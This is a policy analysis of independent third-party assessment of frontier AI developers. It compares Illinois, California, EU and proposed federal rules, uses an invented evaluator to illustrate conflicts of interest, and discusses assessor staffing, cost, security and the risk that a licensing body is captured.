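| Rule | Status | Must developers get an assessment? | Who picks the assessor and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The developer |
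| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | A company that wants an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The auditor's client |
| EU code of practice | In use since 2025 | Yes if they sign it, with exceptions | The developer |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Signatories promise to use an outside auditor | Apparently the company |

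Illinois has the firmest American requirements. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, and they will assess how a developer handles catastrophic risks. But the law names no body to license them. Kalkar and colleagues don't describe who will receive the audit reports or what will follow a bad one. These points will largely determine whether the audits change anything, because a developer has much less to fear from a report that only its managers read than from one that goes to the state attorney general.

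California has started by setting rules for assessors. Under SB 813, an organisation can earn official status as an independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing a state agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. No company has to hire an IVO, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to. Registration under AB 1405 will show who is auditing AI systems but will not by itself make them independent.

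A Connecticut pilot scheme enacted in May 2026 lets the state approve up to five IVOs to carry out voluntary assessments. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, which gives companies a reason to take part but also a reason to look for the most lenient IVO.

A developer that signs the EU code may skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. It must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and include any outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality allows. The public may get a summary.

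The code also bars a company from proceeding with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the company itself judges whether they are. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. An unfavourable evaluation doesn't automatically lead to a fine or an order, but it could give the AI Office a reason to investigate.

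Who counts as independent under the code is less settled. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have. By then, signatories had been following the code for months, presumably using their own interpretations.

The White House accord is the weakest of the five. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it has no legal force and gives no one the power to make a company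 fix a serious fault that an auditor finds. Kalkar and colleagues fear that such self-regulation will devalue independent verification.

Congress has stronger proposals before it. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. It was still a bill in Kalkar and colleagues' survey, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

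A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and would override some state laws. It would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would stop developers from using the courts to punish an honest IVO, but it would also prevent people harmed by a careless assessment from suing the IVO responsible.

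Anthropic has circulated its own bill. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. If an assessor reported badly neglected safeguards but no such risk, the government would not act under the bill.

### One evaluator under AEF-1 and Illinois law

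Lantern, an invented evaluator with eight staff and a budget of $4 million a year, is about to assess a large developer called Calder. Calder gives Lantern free use of its models, worth $300,000 a year. One of Lantern's donors, who holds Calder shares, provides $1 million. Priya, an engineer at Lantern, used to work at Calder and kept her shares.

AEF-1 is strictest about Priya, who must leave the assessment because she owns shares directly. If she sold them, the share rule would no longer exclude her, even if she had helped build the system her colleagues were about to test. A cooling-off period like the one recommended in *Frontier AI Auditing* would address that problem.

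If Lantern applied the standard as SecureBio does, it could accept the free access as long as Calder did not make that access depend on the results, and it would disclose the arrangement. The share rule would not apply to the donor, because the donor doesn't evaluate anything. Lantern could keep the donor's money but would probably have to disclose the connection. The donor supplies a quarter of Lantern's budget and is the largest of the three financial ties, yet it is covered by the standard's weakest safeguard.

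Suppose Calder wants to hire Lantern for its annual audit under Illinois' SB 315. Calder will choose and pay its auditor, so "financially independent" can't rule out an ordinary audit fee. It is less clear whether Lantern's free use of the models for its other research would count against it. Lantern could remove the doubt by paying the $300,000 itself, or 7.5% of its budget.

The donor's money comes from a shareholder, not from Calder, so Lantern could argue that it doesn't depend on the company. Priya's shares might not matter either if Illinois applies the test to the audit organisation rather than each employee. On that reading, AEF-1 is stricter about Priya and the Illinois law might be stricter about free access, but neither would make Lantern give up the donor.

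An evaluator with METR's funding policy could not accept Calder's fee, so it would have to audit the company for free or leave paid audits to firms with looser rules.

### Staff, cost and security

Strict independence rules may leave too few people to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues say that qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warns in *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of one of its reports, that overly strict or concentrated credentialing could restrict the supply further. In the EU, a shortage could also weaken the duty to use outside evaluators, because the more people the AI Office excludes as insufficiently independent, the more easily a developer can say that it looked for an evaluator and found none.

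Assessing frontier developers would not take many teams, though. Suppose the FRONTIER AI Act covered six companies, with two assessments each per year. METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research took about 11 weeks. At that rate, one team could do four assessments a year, and three teams could do all 12. But each team would need specialists in biology, cybersecurity, information security and model behaviour, and few organisations have all of these. Both *Frontier AI Auditing* and Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations work together on one assessment.

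Cost is a weak objection to assessing frontier developers. At $2 million each, those 12 assessments would cost $24 million a year, about a third of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. Cost is a stronger objection to Kalkar and colleagues' proposal that IVOs also assess some products built on frontier models, such as a tutor for schools or a tool that screens job applicants. A small company might struggle to pay for an assessment, even on a sliding scale. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore limit assessments to uses that pose serious risks and that existing regulators can't check adequately.

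New assessors may also find it hard to enter the field. Adan and colleagues cite earlier surveys that found that auditors lacked shared standards and tools, and that most of the work took place in well-resourced countries and institutions. Requirements for secure offices and certified staff could make entry even harder. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for training and new entrants, and let small IVOs meet simpler management requirements.

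Developers have good reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information. An evaluator that held unreleased model weights would be a far more valuable target. In a study supported by Google, the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) compared the risks of different kinds of access and proposed common access tiers with matching security controls.

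Security controls can reduce an assessor's independence. Charnock and colleagues list company-managed devices, escorts and activity logs as possible precautions but warn that too much control over an assessor's notes and records could undermine the assessment. A developer that can read those notes learns what the assessor suspects before the report is finished. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designation body or a trusted contractor vet the evaluators' security. This would make it harder for a developer to reject an unwelcome assessor by calling it insecure.

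### Who controls the licensing body

Licensing moves much of the power over assessment from developers to the licensing body, which developers would have a strong interest in influencing. This can happen even in a mature system such as the PCAOB's. KPMG, one of the large accounting firms the PCAOB inspects, hired several of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to check. KPMG could then improve its paperwork on those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

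A government licensing body might also come under political pressure. The Commerce Department would license assessors under the FRONTIER AI Act, and its secretary has already used CAISI's test of DeepSeek to promote American AI. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might be safer from political changes and could pay experts more than the civil service allows. But it would have to recruit from the same small field as the evaluators and developers. Kalkar and colleagues accept that disclosure and recusal work for financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

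One of their proposals could detect bias without first identifying its cause, such as an assessor's funding or beliefs. Forensic laboratories sometimes mix test cases with known answers into analysts' ordinary work. The same method could show whether AI assessors overlook faults or exaggerate them. A designation body might, for example, plant a safeguard failure in a set of records and ask several IVOs to review that set. This would be much harder with assessors working inside a developer, because the developer would have to help plant the fault and keep it secret from people who talk to its staff every day.
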